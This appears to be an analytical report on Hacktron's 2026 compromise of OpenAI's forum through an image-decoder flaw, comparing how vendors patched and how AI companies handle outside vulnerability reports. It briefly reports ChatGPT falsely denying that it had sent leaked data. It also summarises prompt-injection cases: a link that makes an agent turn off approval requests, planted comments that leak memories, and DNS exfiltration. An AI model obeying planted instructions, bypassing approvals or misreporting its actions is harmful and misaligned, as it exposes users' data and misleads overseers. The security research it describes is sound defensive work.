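Discourse had dealt with the same problem ten years earlier, when a flaw in ImageMagick let attackers run commands through uploaded images. In *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714*, a thread on its support site, the team said "the real fix" was a new base image. ImageMagick's developers had not released a corrected version, so Discourse planned to ship stricter ImageMagick settings in the meantime. Forum owners then had to run the same rebuild command as in 2026.

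It isn't known how many owners rebuilt their forums after the July advisory. Hacktron was still urging them to do so on 13 September, 47 days later. By then an attacker could have read the advisory too, so any forum whose owner had missed it was at greater risk than before.

### The other companies

"Unknown" in this table marks a gap in the available record. A company may still have answered Hacktron promptly. All dates are in 2026.

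| Company or product | Reported | Fixed | Advisory or CVE | Reward | Same flaw as the forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 25 July | 27 July | GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335, 28 July | Unknown | Yes |
| Next.js | Unknown | 25 August | GHSA-2xp9-vwfh-vxw4, 25 August | Unknown | No, CVE-2026-84383 |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | Probably by 6 August | 1 September | CVE-2026-19118, 1 September | Unknown | Unknown |
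| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for Meta; libheif has GHSA-2jg2-4ch7-h545 | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Slack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shopify | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

**Next.js** is Vercel's framework for building websites. Its flaw was easier to reach than the one in Discourse because an attacker didn't need an account. Vercel had already scheduled a security release for 26 August to fix a different critical flaw. When it learned about the image flaw, it moved the release forward by a day. Vercel said it was fixing both at once so that users only had to upgrade once (Next.js, 2026).

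Vercel had announced the original release the previous week, when it expected to fix only one critical flaw. It therefore probably released a fix for the image flaw within about eight days of identifying it, though Hacktron may have reported the flaw earlier.

Story, Rahal and Silbermann (2026) write in *August 2026 Security Release* that the new versions of Next.js work around the flaw by not optimizing AVIF images until a corrected libheif reaches users. Next.js gets libheif through sharp, an image-resizing library, so it also depended on sharp's developers for a fix. They released version 0.35.4 with the corrected decoder, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-84383*. The sharp developers' advisory, reproduced in Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, lowered the severity from "Critical" to "High" because sharp has no networking features of its own. Next.js accepts images over the internet, and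 its developers rated the flaw critical.

Vercel turned off AVIF optimization on the sites it hosts. Vercel (2026) told those customers they didn't need to do anything, and thanked Hacktron for the report.

**GitHub Enterprise Server** is a version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. Hacktron links its attack to CVE-2026-19118 on its project page, but GitHub's *Enterprise Server 3.21 release notes* (2026) describe that flaw as a race condition, meaning a flaw that depends on precise timing. An attacker with write access to a repository could swap an uploaded file after the server had checked it but before the server processed it. GitHub credits its bounty program for the report and mentions neither libheif nor Hacktron.

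Both descriptions could be accurate. The researchers may have used the swap to get a malicious image past a check, and then attacked the decoder. This is a guess, but it would explain why Hacktron calls this an image attack while GitHub treats it as a flaw in its own upload code.

GitHub reserved the CVE number on 6 August, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19118* (2026), so it probably had the report by then. Hacktron says it turned to other applications after reporting the Discourse flaw on 25 July. GitHub therefore probably took between 26 and 38 days to release a fix for five versions of the product.

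Hacktron's claim about **Meta** is harder to assess. Hacktron says it could run commands in the company's "core product suite" by uploading an image. Its page links to a security advisory from libheif's developers, which supports the claim that the decoder had a flaw but doesn't show what the researchers reached at Meta. For **Slack**, Hacktron says it could run commands and leak files, and links only to a short video.

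Hacktron's list also has an entry with the company's name replaced by "Redacted". The flaw there could have exposed users' login tokens and credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Hacktron doesn't explain the redaction. The company may have asked for anonymity, or it may not have finished its repairs.

The page doesn't mention **Shopify**, but Trent relays Hacktron's claim that Shopify was the only company to notice the testing. Hacktron would have trouble knowing this for certain, because another company could have seen the strange uploads and blocked or investigated them without contacting anyone. The claim is safer if it means that only Shopify visibly reacted.

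If the claim is right even in that sense, the other companies missed some fairly obvious signs. Hacktron says some attacks took thousands of uploads, and a company can set an alarm for repeated crashes in its image software. OpenAI was less able to notice such crashes on its forum because Discourse ran the server.

Few statements from the companies themselves are available to check these claims against, and Johnson's article quotes none of them. Vercel and GitHub both run bounty programs that might have paid for the reports, but no amounts are public. OpenAI's $6,500 is the only reward Hacktron mentions in its post and on its project page.

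### The original flaw and the new ones

Hacktron calls HEIF Heist a class of attacks that covers several versions of libheif and a related decoder, libde265, although it introduces HEIF Heist on the same page as "a bug". Johnson also describes it as one "damaging flaw".

The attack on the forum used an old flaw that libheif's developers had already fixed, while the attack on Next.js used a new one, CVE-2026-84383, in how libheif handles an image's transparency data. A malicious file could give an image two sets of this data, one with 8 bits per value and the other with 10 or 12. libheif reserved memory for the smaller set, then wrote the larger one into the same space. Debian's *CVE-2026-84383* explains that the attacker could control how far the data ran past that space and what it contained.

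libheif's developers introduced this flaw in version 1.22.0. That is also the version that fixed CVE-2026-32882, the flaw that Trent and Cornelißen connect with the forum. Someone who upgraded in May to get rid of the old flaw would have installed the new one, which the developers didn't fix until version 1.23.2. Debian 12 and 13 escaped it because their packages were too old to contain the faulty code.

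The Meta advisory also seems to concern a different flaw from the forum's. SecureLayer7 reports that libheif's developers fixed it in version 1.23.2 by checking that the stored image data matches the dimensions the file declares. No public source identifies the decoder flaw for GitHub or Slack.

Discourse and Vercel faced different circumstances, which affects how their responses compare. Discourse had a corrected version of the code available when it received the report. In Vercel's case, the fix had not yet reached most users, so switching off AVIF was a sensible way to protect them quickly. But the announcement put others at risk by drawing attention to a flaw in a library that many other programs were still using.

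### Why fixes failed to reach users

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone telling users that a fix matters, but libheif's developers did not do this for the flaw behind the forum attack. They may not have realized the flaw was dangerous, since a memory error can look like an ordinary crash until someone works out how to exploit it.

Hacktron's researchers found the flaw by looking for missing security fixes, a method an attacker could also have used. They gave Claude a copy of Discourse's software and asked it to inspect the installed libheif package, and Claude found that some fixes were missing.

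The forum's copy of libheif may have had a further problem. Blanco (2026), in *Falla libheif OpenAI*, also reports that the forum ran version 1.19.7, which is newer than Debian 12's standard package. Debian's *libheif*, a page that tracks the package, shows 1.19.7 in a separate archive called "backports", which offers newer software to people who are staying on an older Debian release. (Despite the name, the archive holds whole new versions and not single fixes.)

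Discourse probably got its copy from that archive. Debian's security team normally leaves updates there to the people who upload the packages. The tracking page still lists 1.19.7 in the archive, although Debian 13 had already moved to 1.23.6. If the forum's copy came from there, Debian's August update would not have fixed it.

The forum would also have been missing fixes that developers *had* labeled. Debian's *CVE-2026-47178* describes a flaw that lets a malicious image redirect the program to an address the attacker chooses. The flaw affects versions 1.19.0 to 1.21.2, including the forum's. Ubuntu released a fix on 29 June, 26 days before the break-in, and warned in *USN-8479-1* (2026) that attackers might use the flaw to run their own code. Debian did not fix it in Debian 13 until August.

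If the forum was running an unmodified copy of 1.19.7, a public warning about a serious flaw in that version had been available for nearly four weeks. That makes the missing label a weaker excuse for Discourse, although there is no evidence that Hacktron used this flaw.

Keeping up with these warnings has become difficult. Debian's *Information on source package libheif* lists 45 libheif flaws with CVE numbers from 2026, compared with three from 2025. It also lists 17 unresolved issues with no CVE number. All 17 affect Debian 13 and seven affect Debian 12, but Debian's testing version has fixes for 16 of the 17. Many security scanners search for CVE numbers, so they can miss these issues even when libheif's developers have published advisories.

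Debian at first copied selected fixes into version 1.19.8, but eventually upgraded Debian 13 to version 1.23.6. A full upgrade brings in every correction, including any that nobody labeled. It also brings in new code, which is how people who upgraded to 1.22.0 got CVE-2026-84383. For a library with this many flaws, I think the newer version is still the better choice, especially if the image software also runs in a sandbox.

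Hacktron's advice to install libheif 1.23.2 or later is already out of date. Debian's list includes another memory overflow that the developers fixed only in 1.23.3, so version 1.23.2 still has that flaw.

Other applications remained exposed after Discourse and Next.js released their fixes. On 5 October, 69 days after Discourse published its advisory, Tiron (2026) described in *WordPress libheif RCE* an attack on WordPress sites running on particular versions of Ubuntu and Debian. The attack used pixels the site sent back to learn where data was stored in memory, then used an overflow in libheif to run commands.

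### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI confirmed its fix on the day of the report, faster than any dated fix in the table. Its fix was also easier in one respect, because nobody outside the company had to install anything. GitHub had to prepare and test fixes for five versions of a product that other companies rely on to store their code. A rushed, faulty update could have cut those companies off from their work.

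The best comparisons for OpenAI's speed are the services that Vercel and Discourse host themselves. Vercel doesn't say how long it took to turn off AVIF on its sites, and Discourse's timeline doesn't show when it patched each hosted forum, so we can't tell whether OpenAI was unusually fast for a company repairing its own service. Discourse's two days seem at least as impressive to me as OpenAI's speed, since Discourse also added a sandbox and had to prepare a fix for forums it didn't control.

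OpenAI was less open than Discourse, Vercel and GitHub, partly because it had no customers who needed to install an update. The other three did, so they had to publish something. Meta and Slack were probably in OpenAI's position for the services they run, but too little is known about their responses to say whether they were more open.

Vercel sent its hosted customers a notice saying which feature had the flaw, what it had switched off and who had reported the problem, even though those customers, like OpenAI's forum users, had nothing to install. This was easy for Vercel because it was already publishing a notice for people who run Next.js themselves, but OpenAI could have written something similar for its forum users in a few sentences.

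These public notices give little detail, however. GitHub's customers can't tell from its entry that an image decoder may have been involved, and Vercel doesn't say whether it checked for earlier attacks. OpenAI's forum users would have most needed to know whether anyone had checked for earlier attacks, because canceling tokens in July could not protect anything an intruder had already read.

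## How do OpenAI and other AI companies usually treat outside reports?

OpenAI has fixed several serious flaws within days of an outside report, but some researchers waited weeks before anyone at the company examined their reports. Hacktron's report led to a fix in 14 hours, the shortest time among the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

Published cases are a poor sample of the reports OpenAI receives. Security companies write up their successes because it brings in customers, and people whose reports led to no action write up their grievances. OpenAI's confidentiality rule keeps many other reports private. The published cases therefore show how a report can succeed or fail at OpenAI, but outsiders can't use them to work out how often either happens.

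### Reports that OpenAI fixed within days

The case most like Hacktron's came seven weeks earlier. On 4 June 2026 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told OpenAI about a flaw it named AgentForger. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), an attacker could hide instructions in the address of a normal-looking ChatGPT link. If an employee clicked the link, ChatGPT's Agent Builder would create an agent and connect it to the email, files and chat services the employee already used with ChatGPT. It would then turn off approval requests and set the agent to keep taking orders from the attacker. As in Hacktron's attack, the attacker didn't need a flaw in any of those services.

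Zenity reported its flaw through Bugcrowd. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity published 49 days after its report, one day less than Hacktron waited, and praised OpenAI's security team for the fast turnaround.

A flaw in Codex took longer to repair fully. Developers keep parallel versions of their code in "branches", and Codex used a branch's name in its own commands without checking it first. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust put their own commands into a branch name. Codex's container ran those commands, which let the researchers take a GitHub token, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. They could also hide the commands from the user with unusual Unicode characters.

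BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025 and OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December, according to *AI Security*, hasamba's summary of the company's timeline. OpenAI made further fixes on 22 and 30 January, the second of which also reduced the GitHub tokens' access. On 5 February, OpenAI rated the flaw P1 and gave permission to publish.

Those repairs probably could not have stopped Hacktron in July. BeyondTrust had made Codex leak a token, whereas Hacktron took over an employee's account and had Codex use its GitHub access in the normal way.

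Check Point, a large security company, found a leak in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked the sandbox's ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which turn a website's name into a numerical address. A malicious prompt could make ChatGPT split up private text and hide the pieces in the names it looked up, which sent them to the attacker's server. In a demonstration, the researchers extracted a patient's name and medical assessment from a conversation with a custom "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the data anywhere.

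Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) gives the date OpenAI finished deploying the fix (20 February) but not the date of the report, so the response time is unknown. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself. That may well be true, since companies often find the same flaws as outsiders, but outsiders can't check it. The claim could affect whether researchers are paid, because bounty programs generally don't pay for a flaw the company already knows about. Check Point doesn't mention a reward.

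### Reports that stalled

Tenable, another large security company, had trouble delivering a report. On 23 December 2024 it asked OpenAI for a security contact and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. A week later Tenable said it couldn't use that platform. OpenAI pointed it to Bugcrowd again and called the bounty program "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day a staff member confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report.

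Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a flaw that let an attacker plant instructions in, for example, a comment under a news article. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the page, those instructions could make it reveal what it remembered about the user. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system obeys commands in text it was only meant to process. Tenable's timeline lists six requests for a status update between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and no answer to any of them. It ends there, with the flaw still listed as unpatched.

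Tenable did better with its next report, about links that made ChatGPT run a prompt as soon as someone clicked. It reported this on 15 April 2025 and wrote again six days later, and by 30 April OpenAI had sent a fix to all users. On 6 May Tenable noticed that the fix hadn't fully worked, and OpenAI asked it for ideas. The final changes came on 11 July, three days before Tenable's planned publication date. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) shows a gap of 72 days between the first fix and the last. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have retested the repair that Hacktron prompted, and Tenable's experience is a good reason for someone to do so.

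A year later, AgentForger also relied on instructions in a ChatGPT link. OpenAI had evidently not applied the earlier lesson everywhere, although Agent Builder is a different product and may have needed a different fix.

The failure most relevant to Hacktron happened inside Bugcrowd. PromptArmor, which studies threats to AI products, found that OpenAI's log viewer could leak data from other companies' apps. Even if an app blocked a malicious answer from its AI model, the viewer would load an image mentioned in that answer when a developer opened the log to investigate. The image's address could contain the user's private data, and loading the image sent that data to the attacker.

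PromptArmor reported this on 17 November 2025, sent reproduction steps on 20 November, and answered questions on three more days. On 4 December a reviewer closed the report as "Not applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was on the way. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, OpenAI had never seen the original report, because Bugcrowd had handled the first review. PromptArmor is fairly generous about this, noting that prompt injection flaws are hard to fit into existing categories.

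A commenter called bflesch made a similar complaint about a different ChatGPT flaw. He writes that Bugcrowd's reviewers asked for videos and screenshots when a single command would have shown the problem, that he couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI, and that the flaw was fixed only after it drew attention on the forum Hacker News. His account is one-sided, but the PromptArmor case makes it more believable.

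### When a leak might be a hallucination

Two researchers told OpenAI that ChatGPT or a related model had shown them someone else's data, and the two cases turned out differently.

The first case, in May 2025, involved an independent researcher who got replies from OpenAI's audio transcription service that read like answers to other people's questions. One was a financial analysis of an obscure Kazakh company. On 29 May he sent an encrypted email to OpenAI's disclosure address instead of using Bugcrowd, because he objected to Bugcrowd's confidentiality terms. He received an automatic reply, wrote again on 10 June, and went public on 15 July, still without a reply from a person.

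OpenAI explained the next day that when an audio file exceeded a limit, its system cut the input down to nothing, and the model made up an answer to the empty question. The researcher accepted this and apologized for calling it a leak. When he checked the Kazakh company's figures against public filings, they didn't match. OpenAI was right about the substance, but the researcher found that out only after 48 days and a public complaint. A member of OpenAI's security team also wrote that the company was happy for researchers to publish after it had fixed a flaw, which is more relaxed than its written rules.

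The second was Adam Uzonyi, whose $2,000 award was mentioned earlier. According to his reconstruction, a reviewer first closed his report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Bugcrowd's record then listed a follow-up as a duplicate. He filed another report with "URGENT" in the title, and OpenAI eventually reopened the case after an internal review found a real technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions".

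It remains unclear what Uzonyi saw. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) states in its abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but later states that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal information. The second version looks more reliable because it is more specific and less favorable to his case. OpenAI fixed something it considered critical, but no public evidence establishes that a stranger's medical record leaked.

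A reviewer who had seen the transcription case would have had good reason to suspect another hallucination. But someone has to compare the text with OpenAI's own records to find out, because a real leak may depend on rare conditions that a reviewer can't reproduce. Uzonyi proposes sending every report of exposed personal data to a person who can make that comparison before anyone closes the report. This seems right, and it would take little work if such reports are rare.

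### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out bflesch, whose complaint gives no dates.

| Finding | Route | Time to a fix or answer | Known reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron, forum login | Bugcrowd, plus messages on X | About 14 hours | $6,500 |
| Zenity, AgentForger | Bugcrowd | 4 days | None given |
| BeyondTrust, Codex tokens | Not given | 7 days to the first fix, 45 to the last | None given |
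| Tenable, ChatGPT links | Not given | 15 days to the first fix, 87 to the last | None given |
| Transcription service | Email | 48 days to an explanation | None |
| PromptArmor, log viewer | Bugcrowd | Reopened after 66 days | None given |
| Tenable, planted comments | Email | No answer recorded after 76 days | None given |
| Check Point, code sandbox | Not given | Unknown | None given |
| Uzonyi, apparent data leak | Bugcrowd | Unknown | $2,000 |

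The size of the finder's company doesn't explain the differences, since Tenable's reports fall near both ends of the range. The reporting channel doesn't explain them either, because Bugcrowd worked well for Zenity and badly for PromptArmor.

The kind of flaw seems to matter more. OpenAI moved fastest on flaws that let an outsider gain an employee's access or steal a token, which any security reviewer would recognize as serious. The stalled reports mostly involved a model behaving oddly or obeying planted text, which a reviewer could more easily mistake for normal behavior. Hacktron's finding was clearly of the first kind, so Bugcrowd would have been less likely to turn it away.

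Still, Hacktron was sensible to contact friends at OpenAI as a precaution, since PromptArmor's valid report, with reproduction steps, got lost before OpenAI saw it. PromptArmor's experience is a weaker justification for using employees' accounts, because the reviewer closed the report even though PromptArmor had already given a working demonstration.

### How OpenAI compares with the rest of the industry

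The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, gives companies 120 days to release a fix. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories from 2016 to 2026. Where companies released a fix, the median wait each year was between 96 and 119 days. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT and Codex much faster, but it had an advantage because it could make most of its repairs on its own servers, while most of the advisories probably concern software that customers install.

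One flaw in Codex allows a closer comparison. A researcher at Ikotas Labs showed at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, that opening a malicious folder could let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) dates the report to 2 June and the public advisory to 10 September, 100 days later. OpenAI may have released the fix well before the advisory. The case looks ordinary by industry standards. The Codex flaw has a CVE number and a public notice, neither of which OpenAI gave Hacktron's login flaw.

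The most useful evidence for comparing AI companies comes from Whisper Leak, an attack on the encrypted traffic between users and chatbots that affected many of them. The encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still guess the topic from the size and timing of the data packets. Researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by the end of August, the French developer Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), other providers declined to fix it, and several never responded despite repeated attempts to contact them.

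OpenAI was among the quickest to act on this flaw. The report may have received more attention than a stranger's email would because it included technical detail and the researchers coordinated their notifications with Microsoft's security team.

### How often do companies fail to answer?

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection flaws in AI agents that read and send email. Its researchers reported the flaws to 67 vendors, but only 22 acknowledged the problem. These were all four makers of the underlying software frameworks and 18 of the 63 companies that sold finished apps. The researchers received 16 CVE numbers but withheld them when they published because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

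The two-thirds silence rate includes many small companies, and some companies may have read the report without answering, so it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google ignores two reports out of three. The frameworks' perfect score suggests that developers with more technical users are better prepared.

Some AI companies have no way to receive outside reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no disclosure channel. Only 48 mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Companies that make the models had the most complete policies, so OpenAI, with a bounty program and a contact file, is well ahead of the average AI company, though that average is low.

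### The rules at Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and others

Several of OpenAI's competitors have comparable programs. The table compares OpenAI's November 2026 maximum reward and older published rules with Anthropic's May 2026 rules, Microsoft's December 2024 terms for its Copilot assistant, and xAI's contact file, which expired in June 2026. Microsoft's and xAI's terms may have changed since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (Copilot) | xAI |
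|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Bugcrowd | HackerOne | Its own program | HackerOne |
| Maximum reward | $172,000 | Not in the rules | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Safe harbor | For research within its rules | For work it judges to be in good faith | Yes | None in the contact file |
| Flaws at other companies | Help forum excluded | $100, at its discretion, if another company makes the fix | See below | Not stated |
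| Promised first reply | Unknown | Three business days | Unknown | Not stated |
| Publication | With OpenAI's permission | After written confirmation | Unknown | Not stated |

Hacktron would have had much the same trouble at Anthropic, which forbids attacks on any account that isn't the researcher's own and asks people to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. Anthropic also lists "account takeovers" among the findings it doesn't reward. It presumably means takeovers by guessing passwords, since the same line mentions brute-force attacks, and it can make exceptions. But a researcher who read that line literally might not report a login flaw like OpenAI's.

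Anthropic may pay $100 for a report of a flaw that another company must fix, if Anthropic coordinates the repair. That is a token sum for a break-in like the one on the forum, but it gives researchers some reason to tell Anthropic. In its rules, Anthropic also promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws elsewhere.

Microsoft went further by extending its bounty to all its products and "even third-party code", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Under a rule like that, the image flaw in libheif could have earned a reward if it had affected a Microsoft service. Paying for flaws in third-party code is different from letting people attack a supplier's servers, and there is no sign in the short notice that Microsoft allows such attacks.

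The xAI file lists higher rewards than OpenAI offered in the summer. A critical flaw earned at least $10,000 from xAI, while OpenAI's ordinary maximum was probably $6,500. xAI's legal terms are much worse for researchers, because it limits what they could recover from it in a dispute to $200 and does not promise to refrain from legal action against them. In July 2026, ten days before Hacktron's researchers wrote to their friends on X, xAI (2026) was publicly inviting people to contact its engineers there or use its bounty program, whereas OpenAI told researchers in its rules to stay on Bugcrowd.

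Google and Meta are harder to put in the table because their current terms are spread over several programs. Google announced in October 2023 that it would extend its bounties to AI products, which Google (2023) presented as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House. It had paid researchers more than $12 million across all its products the year before. It also keeps a separate channel for abuse of product features. Piao and colleagues found that Meta publishes the factors that lower a payment, such as "limited internal access". Similar information would have been useful to Hacktron, because OpenAI never publicly explained how it arrived at $6,500.

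### Why unsafe model behavior has its own channel

AI companies mostly agree on how to treat reports of security flaws but disagree about reports of model behavior. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, every company that mentioned authorization flaws, such as Hacktron's login flaw, accepted reports of them. Eight of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, and six of the seven that mentioned hallucinations excluded those.

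Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who performs it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Meta wanted results that researchers could reproduce consistently. These are fair objections to paying a bounty for each jailbreak. An engineer can narrow a token's permissions in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to make a language model refuse every harmful request, so the company would have to keep paying bounties indefinitely.

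OpenAI's bounty program originally excluded such reports. But OpenAI promised legal protection for people who studied model behavior within its policy, and left open the possibility of paying for academic work.

The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 brought some of these problems back into scope. OpenAI accepts a report of prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time and makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private data. It also accepts reports of ways to expose the model's hidden reasoning or get around a ban. The program still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private contests for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers must also recommend a fix to receive the top payment of $7,500.

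The two OpenAI teams can pass reports to each other, which matters because many flaws in AI agents are both security and behavior problems. In AgentForger, the link was an ordinary security flaw, but the damage came from an agent that carried out the attacker's instructions. Had the safety program existed when PromptArmor's report was closed, the report would at least have had a category that mentioned prompt injection and leaked data. But a transfer helps only if the first reviewer recognizes what the report is about, which did not happen with PromptArmor's report.

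Anthropic divides reports more sharply by type. It excludes model behavior from its security bounty, takes ordinary jailbreak reports by email, and runs a separate program for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of dangerous biological questions. Participants have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's consent to publish even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

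That secrecy has a decent reason behind it, because a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone hurt a lot of people and might work on other companies' models. But the secrecy means those companies and outside scientists may never learn of the jailbreak. For an ordinary security flaw, Anthropic says it fully supports the researcher's right to publish once the timing is agreed.

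### Proposals for shared reports and wider protection

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and a large group of security, legal and AI researchers proposed changes to this patchwork. They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with common rules for testing. They also wanted companies to accept reports of a much wider range of flaws, including unsafe behavior, and to give the people who report them legal protection. They called for a shared way to pass a report to everyone it affects, which Piao and colleagues call "supply-chain relays".

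The case for a relay is strong when many companies have the same weakness. The Whisper Leak researchers had to chase 28 providers, and the email researchers 67 vendors, mostly without success. A central relay could have sent each report once and tracked who answered. But it would also hold details of many unfixed flaws, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

A relay would have done less for OpenAI's login flaw, which only OpenAI could repair, but it might have helped with the image flaw, the other half of the attack. Hacktron, Discourse, libheif's developers and Debian each had some of the information about the image flaw, and a shared report could have combined it earlier. Software security already has coordination centers that do this kind of work, so AI companies wouldn't have to create a new system.

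Legal protection for outside researchers has widened somewhat. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard promise that companies can make to outsiders who test their AI systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized, not to take legal action against researchers, and to exempt them from some of their terms of service. The companies also agree to support researchers if a third party brings legal claims against them.

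Under a promise like that last one, OpenAI could have told Discourse, or a court, that it considered Hacktron's researchers to be acting in good faith, even though it couldn't authorize the attack on Discourse's server. The promise wouldn't have helped if OpenAI decided that entering employees' accounts wasn't in good faith, and the companies would still make that judgment.

### What OpenAI asks of the companies it reports to

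OpenAI also reports flaws to others, and gives itself much more freedom than it gives people who report flaws to it. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and AI systems find in other companies' software and in open-source code.

| | When OpenAI reports a flaw | When someone reports a flaw to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Usually the owner's procedure, but OpenAI may choose another | Bugcrowd, or an encrypted report for incidents |
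| Bounty programs | OpenAI generally doesn't take part | OpenAI directs researchers to its own |
| Publication | Usually with the owner's consent | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| If the owner doesn't respond | OpenAI may publish | No stated right to publish |
| If the two disagree about severity | OpenAI may publish | OpenAI decides |

OpenAI's rules for reporting flaws in other companies' software differ most clearly from its rules for outside researchers when a company doesn't answer. OpenAI reserves the right to publish a flaw it has found if the software's owner is unresponsive, unlikely to act or not diligent enough. Tenable, PromptArmor and the researcher who reported the transcription problem could each have cited that rule against OpenAI. But OpenAI's 2024 bounty program rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed them to disclose it.

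The same goes for the choice of channel. OpenAI told Tenable that it had to use the bounty program. Nine months later, OpenAI wrote that it would generally stay out of other companies' programs and preferred to email a security team or report privately on GitHub. It doesn't give a reason, but the likely ones are that it doesn't need the money and doesn't want to accept another company's confidentiality terms. The transcription researcher also objected to accepting such terms.

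Some of the asymmetry is reasonable. At least one security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it, whereas anyone can send a report to OpenAI, including people who have mistaken a hallucination for a leak. If every unanswered reporter could publish after a few weeks, some would publish false claims and a few would publish real flaws that OpenAI was still fixing. The outbound policy also covers reviewing code and testing software that OpenAI uses. It doesn't authorize breaking into anyone's live servers, which Hacktron did.

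Those points justify careful review, but a researcher should still have some recourse when the company doesn't respond. OpenAI could give people who report to it the same exceptions it claims for itself, perhaps after a fixed period. OpenAI also avoids fixed periods in its outbound policy and says it may depart from that policy at its discretion.

Anthropic handles the reports it sends to others in a more structured way, at least for open-source software. It gives maintainers a set period to fix the flaw before details become public. Before notifying them, it publishes a "commitment hash", a digital fingerprint of the finding that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the period ends, anyone can check the published report against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered it. Anthropic also keeps withdrawn and duplicate findings on the list, with the reasons where it recorded them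 (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI could use the same method for reports it receives. When a report arrives, Bugcrowd could publish its fingerprint and the date, then later add the dates of the first human review and the fix. This would reveal nothing about an open flaw, but outsiders could eventually check claims such as "we had already found this" or "fixed in 14 hours", for which they now have to accept one side's word.

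## Can disclosure channels keep up when AI helps find the flaws?

AI strains the reporting system by shortening the time between a public fix and a working attack, and by making reports easy to produce whether or not they are right. Hacktron's case is fairly good evidence of the first problem but provides very little evidence about the second.

### What Claude did and what the researchers did

Hacktron's researchers used two versions of Claude. On 23 July they gave the forum software to Claude Opus 4.8, which helped them find the unpatched flaw in the image library. Over several sessions, the model couldn't turn the flaw into a reliable attack. Trent writes that its attack worked only in a simplified test setup.

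Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem in a new session, and it produced a working attack in about three hours. They adapted the attack to the kind of server Discourse uses, and by 06:00 UTC the next day they controlled the forum. "Evening" probably means evening in India, where the researchers are based, because 06:00 UTC was 11 p.m. on the 24th in San Francisco, and an evening release there would have left them very little time.

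The researchers did the rest themselves. They chose OpenAI as the target, suspected that the forum login might lead further, built the test setup, found the login flaw and decided when to stop. No account of the work credits Claude with finding the login flaw.

Johnson reports that Hacktron describes its wider research on image decoders as "led" by its researchers and "assisted" by Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Hacktron's own software. The headlines about Anthropic's model breaking into its rival leave out the researchers and the OpenAI model.

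The night of 24 July was an imperfect comparison of the two Claude models, because by the time Opus 5 came out, the researchers had spent more than a day on the problem and knew which approaches had failed. But they had the same skills and much the same equipment with Opus 4.8, so the newer model probably accounts for most of the sudden progress.

Hacktron says the whole attack took less than 72 hours, which fits its own dates, since testing ended 69 hours after 23 July began in India. The reported AI cost of under $3,000 probably covers the wider project as well. Trent writes that this kind of attack used to take a specialist weeks, but he gives no measurements. Hacktron estimates that in the wider project it took one to three days to go from first probing a server to running commands on it, which also suggests a large saving of time.

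### Hacktron's Chrome tests

Hacktron had already tried something similar in April. Its *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes how Mohan Pedhapati used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Google's Chrome browser built into the chat app Discord. The finished attack opened the computer's calculator as proof that it worked. Building it took a week, $2,283 in AI fees and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, which he spent getting the model out of dead ends.

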